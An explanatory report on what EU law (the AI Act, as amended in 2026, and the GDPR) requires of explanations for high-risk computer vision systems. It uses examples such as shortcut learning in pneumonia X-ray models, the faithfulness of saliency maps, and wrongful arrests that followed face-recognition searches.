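# Explanations for High-Risk Computer Vision Systems: What the Law Requires and What They Deliver

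## What a vision model outputs and what would count as explaining it

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. Hospitals use vision models to flag disease on scans, police forces use them to search photo databases for a face, and carmakers use them to find pedestrians in a camera's view. A mistake can leave a patient untreated or lead to an innocent person being detained. Several laws, including the European Union's AI Act, therefore require that people who use high-risk systems, or are judged with their help, be able to understand the outputs.

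It is hard to explain why a vision model produced a particular output. Almost all current vision models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Their settings, often millions of them, come from training on example images rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The usual technical approach is a heatmap (also called a saliency map), an overlay that marks the parts of an image said to have influenced the model's output. Researchers disagree about whether heatmaps, or explanations of any sort, help a person notice that the model is wrong. Much depends on what the model outputs.

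### Scores, boxes and ranked lists

A classifier gives an image one score for each category on a fixed list. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained such a model on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York. For each X-ray, the model computed the probability of each of nine findings, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and a hernia. To turn a probability into a decision, someone must choose a threshold above which the software flags the image. Zech and colleagues chose theirs to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases in each test set. On new X-rays from the same two hospital systems, 28% of the flagged images were labeled as pneumonia. In a third system, in Indiana, only 1% of all X-rays had that label and 1.3% of the flagged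 ones did, which amounts to about 75 false alarms for every real case.

A detector also locates objects. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, such as "pedestrian, 0.87". A box records where the model placed an object, while a heatmap is meant to show which pixels led it to do so, and these can lie in different parts of the picture. A box is still easy to mistake for an explanation, because it points at something and can look like a heatmap on a screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for head scans that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. Unless the manufacturer specifies, a doctor using such a tool cannot know whether a highlighted region is the finding or the supposed reason for it.

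A face matcher compares two photographs. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the steps as NIST, the US standards institute, tests them. Software finds and aligns the face in each photo, uses a network to turn each face into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and compares the two vectors to produce a similarity score. The system's owner sets the threshold above which the score counts as a match.

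These scores have no common unit. Grother reports the scores several algorithms gave two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2024 returned 6803.72 and one from 2025 returned 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because on each algorithm's scale photos of two different people score that high less than once in two million comparisons. An algorithm from 2014 returned 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118, but it failed to match the photos because on its scale photos of different people score that high about once in 500 comparisons.

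In a police search, the software compares one photo with a whole database. Grother distinguishes "lights out" identification, where the system automatically returns a result that scores above a threshold, from investigation, where it returns a ranked list of the highest-scoring candidates for a person to review. Without a threshold, the list is never empty, even when the person in the photo is not in the database.

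Facial recognition is now very accurate on good images. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the right person ranked first in all 3,513 searches against about 180,000 police photos. At thresholds from 3052 to 3981, the algorithm returned no false candidates and missed no one who was in the database. Lowering the threshold to 2010 produced a false candidate in 5% of searches for people who were not in the database, and raising it to 7727 made the system miss 5% of the people who were. The faces in these test photos measured about 200 pixels from eye to eye. Surveillance footage is often far worse, and Grother shows that an image of 32 by 24 pixels can score high against a stranger.

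In November 2023, a man allegedly tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, a sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance photos through a face search, which returned Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked his photo from a lineup, and police arrested him in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. According to Hoodline (2026), the lawsuit alleges that investigators treated a similarity score of 93 percent as near-certain identification. The meaning of such a score depends on how often photos of different people reach it in that system, with images that poor, so it does not mean there is a 93 percent chance that two photos show the same man.

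### One X-ray, from pixels to score

The software first shrinks the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 brightness values. The network's first layer slides small filters across this grid. Each filter is a small table of numbers, and it produces a new grid with high values wherever the patch beneath it fits the filter's pattern, such as an edge between a dark area and a bright one. The next layer applies its own filters to those grids, so it responds to combinations of edges, and later layers respond to textures and larger shapes. The grids also become coarser. In the network that Zech and colleagues used, the last ones have only 7 by 7 cells, and each cell summarises a large patch of the chest. The network reduces these grids to a short list of numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A face matcher works in much the same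 way but stops at the list of numbers, which is its feature vector.

Training sets all 6,963,081 numbers in the model's filters and weights by repeatedly adjusting them to give fewer wrong answers on the training images. This procedure does not favour medical signs over anything else that predicts the label. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the real task.

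Zech and colleagues found a large difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so knowing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was correct for more than 99.9% of X-rays from either place, partly because of a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Classifiers like these are usually measured by AUC, the chance that a random sick patient is scored above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia network reached 0.931 at the two hospital systems it had trained on and 0.815 in Indiana. When the researchers chose training sets in which both hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network performed almost equally well at the training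 hospitals (0.739) and in Indiana (0.732), which is good evidence that it had been using the difference in rates. The researchers could not establish everything else that may have contributed.

A shortcut can also be a real medical object. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that one classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains. Its AUC was 0.770 on images of patients who had no drain because they had not yet been treated.

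### Who wants an explanation, and of what

The word "explanation" covers answers to different questions, depending on who asks. An overseer, such as a radiologist or an officer reviewing a candidate list, is assigned to monitor a system and accept, reject or override its output. An affected person is someone about whom others make a decision with the system's help. Developers and auditors deal with the model as a whole.

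| | Pneumonia flag on an X-ray | Candidate list from a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer, at the moment of decision | Does this patient have pneumonia, or is this a false alarm? | Is any of these people the one in the footage? |
| Affected person, afterwards | Did the flag change my treatment, and did a doctor check it? | Why was I on the list, and what else did the police have? |
| Developer or auditor | What does the model rely on across thousands of images, and will it work in another hospital? | How often does the search return strangers, and with what sort of photo? |

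Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, from systemic oversight, as when a developer watches for declining accuracy over many patients and retrains the model. One person can do both jobs, but they require different information. Discovering that the pneumonia network relied on the hospital's identity required data from three hospital systems, because a radiologist could not have detected this from any single X-ray.

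Dillon, by contrast, knew that the answer was wrong and needed to know how a list of leads had turned into an arrest. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that officers built a case to confirm the software's answer when they could have tested it. The ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* adds that their warrant application omitted a licence-plate search that had found no trace of his car near the restaurant. These are one party's claims in a pending case, but if they are true, a heatmap over Dillon's face would not have explained anything that mattered to him.

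The same goes for Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Kentucky police arrested over a bad cheque after a face search. He cleared himself by showing that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his suit go ahead in November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling depends on what the detective did with the match, not on how the algorithm produced it.

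Developers and users can want different things from an explanation without noticing. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, observe that AI experts tend to value transparency and traceability, while clinicians want help with the decision in front of them. The paper excluded 192 articles after full-text review, 90 of them because no health professional had taken part in judging the explanations.

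### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations of vision models are post hoc, meaning they are computed for a model that was not built to be understood. The standard example is a heatmap, which an attribution method produces by scoring each pixel or region for its influence on the model's output. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, which computes its output through steps a person can read. For example, a skin-cancer model might first score named signs such as "irregular border" and then calculate its prediction from those scores alone.

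Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as a patient's pneumonia score, while a global explanation describes the model's general behaviour. Overseers and affected people mostly ask for local explanations. An auditor who wants to know whether a model depends on metal tokens needs a global explanation or a great many local ones.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

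An explanation can be faithful or plausible, and the two qualities have little to do with each other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They wrote about language models, but the same distinction applies to images. Plausibility varies with the audience, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out, and researchers can measure it by asking users. They cannot measure faithfulness that way, because a person who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

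A heatmap can look plausible without being faithful to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this using a network trained to recognise everyday objects and a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. The experiment replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. The heatmap from Guided Backpropagation, a popular attribution method, did not change, even though the network could no longer recognise birds. A simple edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures. The heatmap was plausible because it traced the bird's outline, but unfaithful because it hardly depended on the model. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM, which is common in medical imaging, did change when the weights changed. Passing this test is a minimum requirement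 and does not prove that a map shows what the model used.

If the pneumonia network produced an overlay that neatly followed the lungs, it would reassure a radiologist even if the score came mostly from signs of which hospital took the image. A faithful overlay might highlight a metal token in the corner, which would look absurd but be far more useful. It might also show no clear spot, because many parts of an image can identify the hospital. In a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions on the 7 by 7 grid were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

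Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it, and their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending. They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether people decide better with the explanation than without it. Suppose a faulty tool highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions. An explanation can therefore help without being faithful, and the reverse is presumably also possible, so usefulness and faithfulness need separate evidence.

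Jacovi and Goldberg treat "interpretable by design" as a claim that needs to be verified. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and type of input. There is still no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

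Plausibility matters even more because overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Gaube and colleagues list conditions that worsen oversight, including long stretches of passive monitoring and productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Face search makes checking harder because the software selects people who resemble the suspect, so a false candidate usually looks right. The ACLU, which represents Dillon, argues that this misleads witnesses when police put the lookalike in a lineup. An officer who compares the two photos by eye can be misled by the same resemblance.

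Defenders of heatmaps argue that even an imperfect overlay is a safeguard, because it gives an overseer the chance to catch a model relying on the wrong part of an image. Advocates of models that are interpretable by design reply that high-risk decisions should not rest on a reconstruction of how a model reached its output when the model itself could be readable. Others would put the effort into testing. They argue that protecting patients and suspects depends on knowing how often a system fails, and on whom, before anyone relies on it.

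## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk vision systems

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted it in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke merges the changes into the original text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

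Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital or police force, uses the system in its work. For high-risk systems, providers must enable deployers to interpret the outputs, deployers must appoint competent overseers, and some affected people have a right to an explanation. The Act does not name heatmaps or any other method of explanation. Several of its key provisions apply only "where applicable" or "as appropriate", so how much a provider has to explain is debatable.

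### Which vision systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Article 6(2) covers systems intended for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Article 6(1) covers systems that are products under one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The first entry in Annex III is biometrics. It includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their faces or other features with a database, as when police search for a match to a surveillance photo. It excludes one-to-one verification, such as a passport gate checking a traveller's face against the passport photo. The same face-matching software can therefore be high-risk in one use and not in another. The biometrics entry also covers systems that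 infer emotions and systems that sort people by sensitive or protected attributes inferred from their faces or bodies. Other entries in Annex III list uses that can involve cameras, such as watching students for cheating during tests and identifying people at borders.

Medical software can be high-risk under Section A of Annex I, which includes the EU's medical-device regulation. Software that flags pneumonia on X-rays, for example, is high-risk if that regulation requires an outside assessment. The AI Act's duties then apply directly, although the 2026 amendment allows exceptions. The new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws in Section A already protect people equally well, and allows it to limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including those on transparency and human oversight.

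Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and ships. Article 2(2) exempts these products from almost the whole Act, including the articles on transparency, oversight and explanation. A carmaker whose software detects pedestrians therefore has no direct duty under the Act to make a detection interpretable. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under each sector's own law. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, the sector laws are expected to incorporate matching requirements "in due course". The amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

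| Vision system | Place in the Act | Do the transparency and oversight duties apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Police search of a face database | Annex III, point 1 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Passport gate comparing one face with one photo | Excluded from Annex III, point 1 | No |
| Software that flags disease on scans | Annex I, Section A, if it needs an outside assessment | Yes, from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits them |
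| Pedestrian detection in a car | Annex I, Section B | No, only through vehicle law |
| Camera that stops a machine when a hand comes near | Annex I, Section B | No, only through machinery law |

Factories use many vision systems for quality control, and the amendment is meant to exclude the harmless ones from the high-risk category. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component. Article 6(1b) removes this exclusion if the system's failure would endanger health and safety. A camera on a packaging machine that rejects crooked labels is not a safety component, but it becomes one if it also stops the blades when it detects a hand. The boundary is less clear for a camera that checks for cracks in a part that someone's safety will later depend on. Its maker may call this quality control, but a missed crack could injure someone,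 and the two paragraphs do not specify how direct the danger has to be. The exclusion makes little difference for software that reads medical scans, because such software can be a medical device in its own right rather than a component of another product.

Article 6(3) provides a different exemption for systems listed in Annex III. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or merely prepares for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The seller of a face-search tool might argue that a ranked list of candidates only prepares for an officer's judgement. The Commission's view of that argument matters because a provider who claims the exemption makes the initial assessment itself. The provider must document the assessment and register the system, and a regulator can later overrule it.

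The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. On 19 May it released a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which includes examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), the draft makes clear that a system can be high-risk even if a human is involved or makes the final decision. This fits the rest of the Act, which requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If a human reviewer were enough to exempt a system, the category would be nearly empty.

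The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 June (Management Solutions, *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the July amendment, still lists the guidelines as forthcoming, and no final version appears to have been published by early December 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day expects in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) that they will become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act.

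### What providers must build and disclose

Article 13(1) contains the main transparency duty. Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough, by design, for deployers to "interpret" what it outputs and put that output to proper use. They must also supply instructions for use, and Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents, some of which are required only under certain conditions.

| Provision | What the provider must supply | Qualifying words |
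|---|---|---|
| 13(1) | A design that lets deployers interpret outputs | "sufficiently"; "appropriate type and degree" |
| 13(3)(b)(ii) | The expected accuracy, and known circumstances that could change it | None |
| 13(3)(b)(iv) | A description of any features that help explain an output | "where applicable" |
| 13(3)(b)(v) | Performance for particular groups of people | "when appropriate" |
| 13(3)(b)(vii) | Information that helps deployers interpret outputs | "where applicable" |
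| 13(3)(d) | The oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting outputs | None |

The Act requires providers to disclose a system's accuracy, but they have to describe an explanation feature, such as a heatmap, only if the system has one. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied, for example, was less accurate in Indiana than at the hospitals whose data it was trained on. A provider that knew this about its own product would have to tell hospitals that accuracy depends on where they use it.

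Article 13(3)(d), the entry on technical aids, has no qualifier, but it only obliges the provider to describe the measures it has "put in place". It does not specify which measures the system needs. Annex IV, on technical documentation, also requires the provider to assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs, and to keep that assessment on file for regulators. A provider that offers no explanations should therefore be able to show why its deployers can manage without them.

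### Must the outputs be explainable?

Legal writers read Article 13 in two ways. On the stricter reading, a provider must make individual outputs explainable, so that a radiologist can find out why the model gave a patient a high score. The structure of the article supports this reading. Paragraph 1 governs the design of the system, while paragraphs 2 and 3 cover the instructions for use. If good instructions were enough, paragraph 1 would add little. A radiologist would also struggle to interpret a pneumonia score without knowing whether it came from the lungs or from a metal token in the corner of the image.

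On the looser reading, a provider only has to give deployers enough information to use the system properly. Interpreting an output can mean just knowing what it stands for. Each face matcher, for example, has its own scale for similarity scores. An officer reading a score needs to know how often photos of two different people score that high, which a heatmap over the face would not show. Article 13(3)(b)(iv) also favours the looser reading. It requires providers to describe explanation features only "where applicable", which implies that a lawful system may have none.

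Supporters of the stricter reading could reply that the qualifier is there for models that are interpretable by design and need no separate explanation feature. That is possible, but two words are weak evidence for it. The legislators could demand explanations explicitly, as they did for affected people in Article 86, but in Article 13 they chose the vaguer verb "interpret". It is also hard to read Article 86's demand into Article 13, because the transparency that Article 13(1) requires must serve the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter.

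The looser reading therefore fits the text better, but it still requires more than a manual. The system must be designed so that a deployer can make sense of its outputs. The standard can also rise over time, because Article 8(1) ties compliance to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If researchers agreed on a reliable way to explain a vision model's outputs, a provider would find it harder to justify leaving it out. They have not yet agreed on one, because there is no settled way to measure whether an explanation is faithful. No court has to choose between the readings until the article applies.

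### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 concerns the people who watch the system in use. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with suitable interface tools. Under Article 14(4), the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
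- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) correctly interpret the output;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- (e) stop the system safely.

Point (c) comes closest to requiring an explanation. Overseers must be able to interpret outputs correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A heatmap is presumably one of these tools, but it is optional because the text mentions such tools only as an example. The text also refers only to tools that are "available", so it doesn't require anyone to develop better ones.

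The word "correctly" matters for providers who add heatmaps, because a plausible but unfaithful heatmap would lead a radiologist to misinterpret the output. It could also strengthen the automation bias that overseers are supposed to guard against under point (b). A provider who relies on heatmaps to satisfy Article 14 would therefore need evidence that they help overseers, and the Act does not treat the presence of a heatmap as proof of this.

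Point (a) can be met without explaining individual outputs. For example, a radiologist can learn from test results that a tool raises many false alarms in hospitals with little pneumonia, which is an important limit. But point (a) also requires overseers to be able to detect anomalies, and they cannot detect a shortcut like the pneumonia network's from a single image.

Under Article 14(5), a deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must record who they were. This check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to detention, so national legislators could remove the safeguard where people need it most. Even where the check applies,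 the article does not require the two people to look for other evidence, so they might compare only the same two photographs. Because face search selects lookalikes, both can make the same mistake.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A police force that submits a small, blurred image of a face to a system designed for custody photos would have trouble meeting that duty. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists in decisions about them, although a separate directive governs what police must disclose.

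When police search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26(10) also requires them to get authorisation, at the latest within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Putting a name to an unknown face on a shop's camera, as the police did when they arrested Robert Dillon in Florida, would probably fall within that exception. Whether or not they need authorisation, police must record each use in the case file, and they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely" on the system's output.

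The ban on relying solely on the output is similar to the limit the federal judge set in the Kentucky case, where an uncorroborated match was the only basis for an arrest. It would protect someone in Dillon's position less, because the police also had a restaurant employee who picked his photo from a lineup. An EU force could cite such a witness as additional evidence, even though the face search had supplied the lookalike.

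### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only provision that entitles an affected person to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

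Article 86 requires a deployer to explain the decision, so the deployer does not have to reconstruct the model's calculations. This may be an advantage for face search, because the explanation would have to cover how a list of possible matches led to an arrest, which is what someone in Dillon's position needs to know.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 was a late addition to the Act. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, traces it to the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the member states' common position contained it. This may explain why it fits awkwardly with the rest of the Act, which mostly regulates products.

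The reach of the right to an explanation depends on what "on the basis of" means. Recital 171, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, narrows the right to decisions that rest mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a wider reading that covers any use of the output that could substantially influence the outcome. They argue that the legislators must have meant to go further than existing data-protection law, which already covers largely automated decisions. If an officer reviewed a match before ordering an arrest, the suspect would still have a right to an explanation under the wider reading, but under the narrower one the police could answer that their decision rested mainly on the officer's own comparison.

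The right under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and medical devices are in Annex I. A patient whose cancer went untreated because software missed it on a scan therefore usually has no claim under Article 86, although the software is high-risk. The right can apply if a medical system also has an Annex III use, such as emergency triage. It excludes safety components in critical infrastructure, including road traffic (Annex III, point 2). EU or national law can restrict the right further, which matters most for police work, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

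Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that the right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, which excludes any system that the provider has validly exempted as low-risk under Article 6(3). In their view, a deployer cannot use the same argument. A police force that bought a high-risk system, for example, could not refuse an explanation by claiming that it had used the system only for preparatory work. Otherwise, deployers could decide for themselves whether they owed an explanation.

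Enforcement of Article 86 is weaker than for the other duties. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of listed provisions, which include the duties of providers and the duties of deployers under Article 26, but not Article 86. A deployer that refuses an explanation can still face consequences, because Article 99(1) obliges member states to set penalties for any infringement, and the person can complain to the national authority. How effective these measures are will vary by country. Each state also decides how far it can fine its own public bodies, such as police forces.

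The 2026 amendment closed this gap for a small group of systems. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models and systems that form part of very large online platforms. It can fine breaches of any provision that applies to them, whether or not Article 99(4) lists it. It has powers over deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider, so national authorities still supervise an ordinary hospital or police force.

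### When the duties start, and whether Article 86 already has

The amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 (16 months later than planned) and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 (a year later). According to Recital 40 of the amending regulation, this was because technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

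Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. A hospital could therefore buy a scan reader in 2029 that does not have to meet the requirements, if the maker first sold that model before August 2028 and has not significantly changed its design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

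It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 has already started, although on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 113 makes that the general starting date for the Act. For high-risk systems, it postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Before the amendment, Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, gave the same starting date for the right, and the new wording of Article 113 does not change it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compliance alert, also gives that date for all remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* likewise warns against assuming a blanket extension and advises checking each provision separately.

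The right in Article 86 depends on rules that do not apply yet. It covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. Article 6 is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it will not classify any Annex III system until December 2027. One could apply Article 86 sooner by relying on Annex III alone, since it lists systems by use and has the words "high-risk AI systems" in its heading, but this would leave out the exemption for low-risk uses, which is also in Article 6. The right would then be broader during the waiting period than after it, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

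Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion. Apart from its bans, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of systems placed on the market before December 2027 only if the design changes significantly from that date. Every system in use today falls into this group. A police force that received a request for an explanation now could argue that this provision exempts it, and some private deployers could keep making that argument for years.

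There is a reasonable argument for the opposite result, that the right to an explanation is already in effect for the uses listed in Annex III. The official reasons for the delay were missing standards and missing authorities, and a deployer needs neither to tell someone what part a system played in a decision. Recital 39 justifies the relief for older systems mainly by the time providers need and the burden of further certification, which also have little to do with explaining a decision. A court could accept this argument if it gave weight to the purposes of the delay and the relief.

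The wording makes that outcome less likely. Article 86 probably applies formally, but to no system before 2 December 2027. Recital 40 explains the new dates but doesn't address the right to an explanation, the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline gives no date for it, and no authority or legal scholar appears to have published a view since the amendment. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, people who want an explanation of a decision will have to rely mainly on data-protection law.

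## What data-protection, medical-device and transport rules add

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right to an explanation only when a decision about them was fully automated, whether or not the system is high-risk. Medical-device and transport rules mostly require manufacturers to show that a product performs well, and seldom require anyone to explain a particular output.

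### Fully automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, and recitals are not binding by themselves, so legal scholars argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

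The Court of Justice of the EU settled that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it cited trade secrecy to withhold the rest. The score it disclosed even suggested that her credit was very good.

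An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the firm should hand over her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice of the EU, however, held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" and allow the person to understand which of their personal data the process used. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it.

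The court also suggested that in a credit case it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €200 a month higher.

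### When the personal data are pixels

Suppose a bank lets people open accounts by phone. Its software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity card and rejects the application if the similarity score is too low. The AI Act does not list this as high-risk because it is one-to-one verification. But if no employee reviews the rejection, the GDPR probably gives the applicant a right to an explanation, since recital 71 cites the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant effect.

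The bank could easily name the data it used, which are the two photos and the feature vectors computed from them. Listing thousands of brightness values would be as useless to the applicant as the formula the court rejected. A better answer would describe the comparison in a few sentences, give the score and the threshold, and state how often two photos of the same person score below that threshold. This would explain the procedure, but not why these two photos scored so low.

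A counterfactual explanation could fill that gap, but it is harder to write for images than for data such as income, because a change to one pixel means nothing to a person. Researchers have also shown that tiny changes spread across an image, invisible to the eye, can reverse a network's output. Reporting such a change would be truthful but wouldn't help the applicant. A bank would do better to test changes that people can recognise, such as brighter light or no glasses, and report which of them would have led the system to accept the applicant.

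The judgment neither requires heatmaps nor rules them out, but the words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful. Guided Backpropagation would be a poor way to meet that requirement, because it outlined a bird just as neatly after researchers had erased everything the network had learned. An explanation must also be intelligible, and a faithful heatmap may not be. An applicant shown a map that highlights their nose and left cheek still does not know what was wrong with those areas or what to do about it.

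Explaining a face match can also disclose another person's data. If a shop's cameras wrongly match a visitor with someone on its list of banned customers, the visitor will want to see the listed photo, which shows a stranger. The Court of Justice of the EU held that an organisation in this position must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to trade secrets, such as details of the matching software. The Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

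Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions based on face data used to identify someone, because these data belong to a specially protected category. Such decisions are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and few shops could meet either condition.

Most high-risk vision systems have a person between the output and the decision, which usually takes them outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice limited this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could well apply to a camera system if a guard ejects everyone it flags. The argument is weaker when a radiologist reads the X-ray as well as the software's pneumonia score, but it would be stronger if records showed that the radiologist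 almost never departed from the score.

People can normally obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them, even when a human makes the decision. The court confirmed that this right covers profiles the organisation generates itself. A patient could therefore ask a hospital for the scan and the score, but could not use Article 15(1)(h) to demand an explanation of the score.

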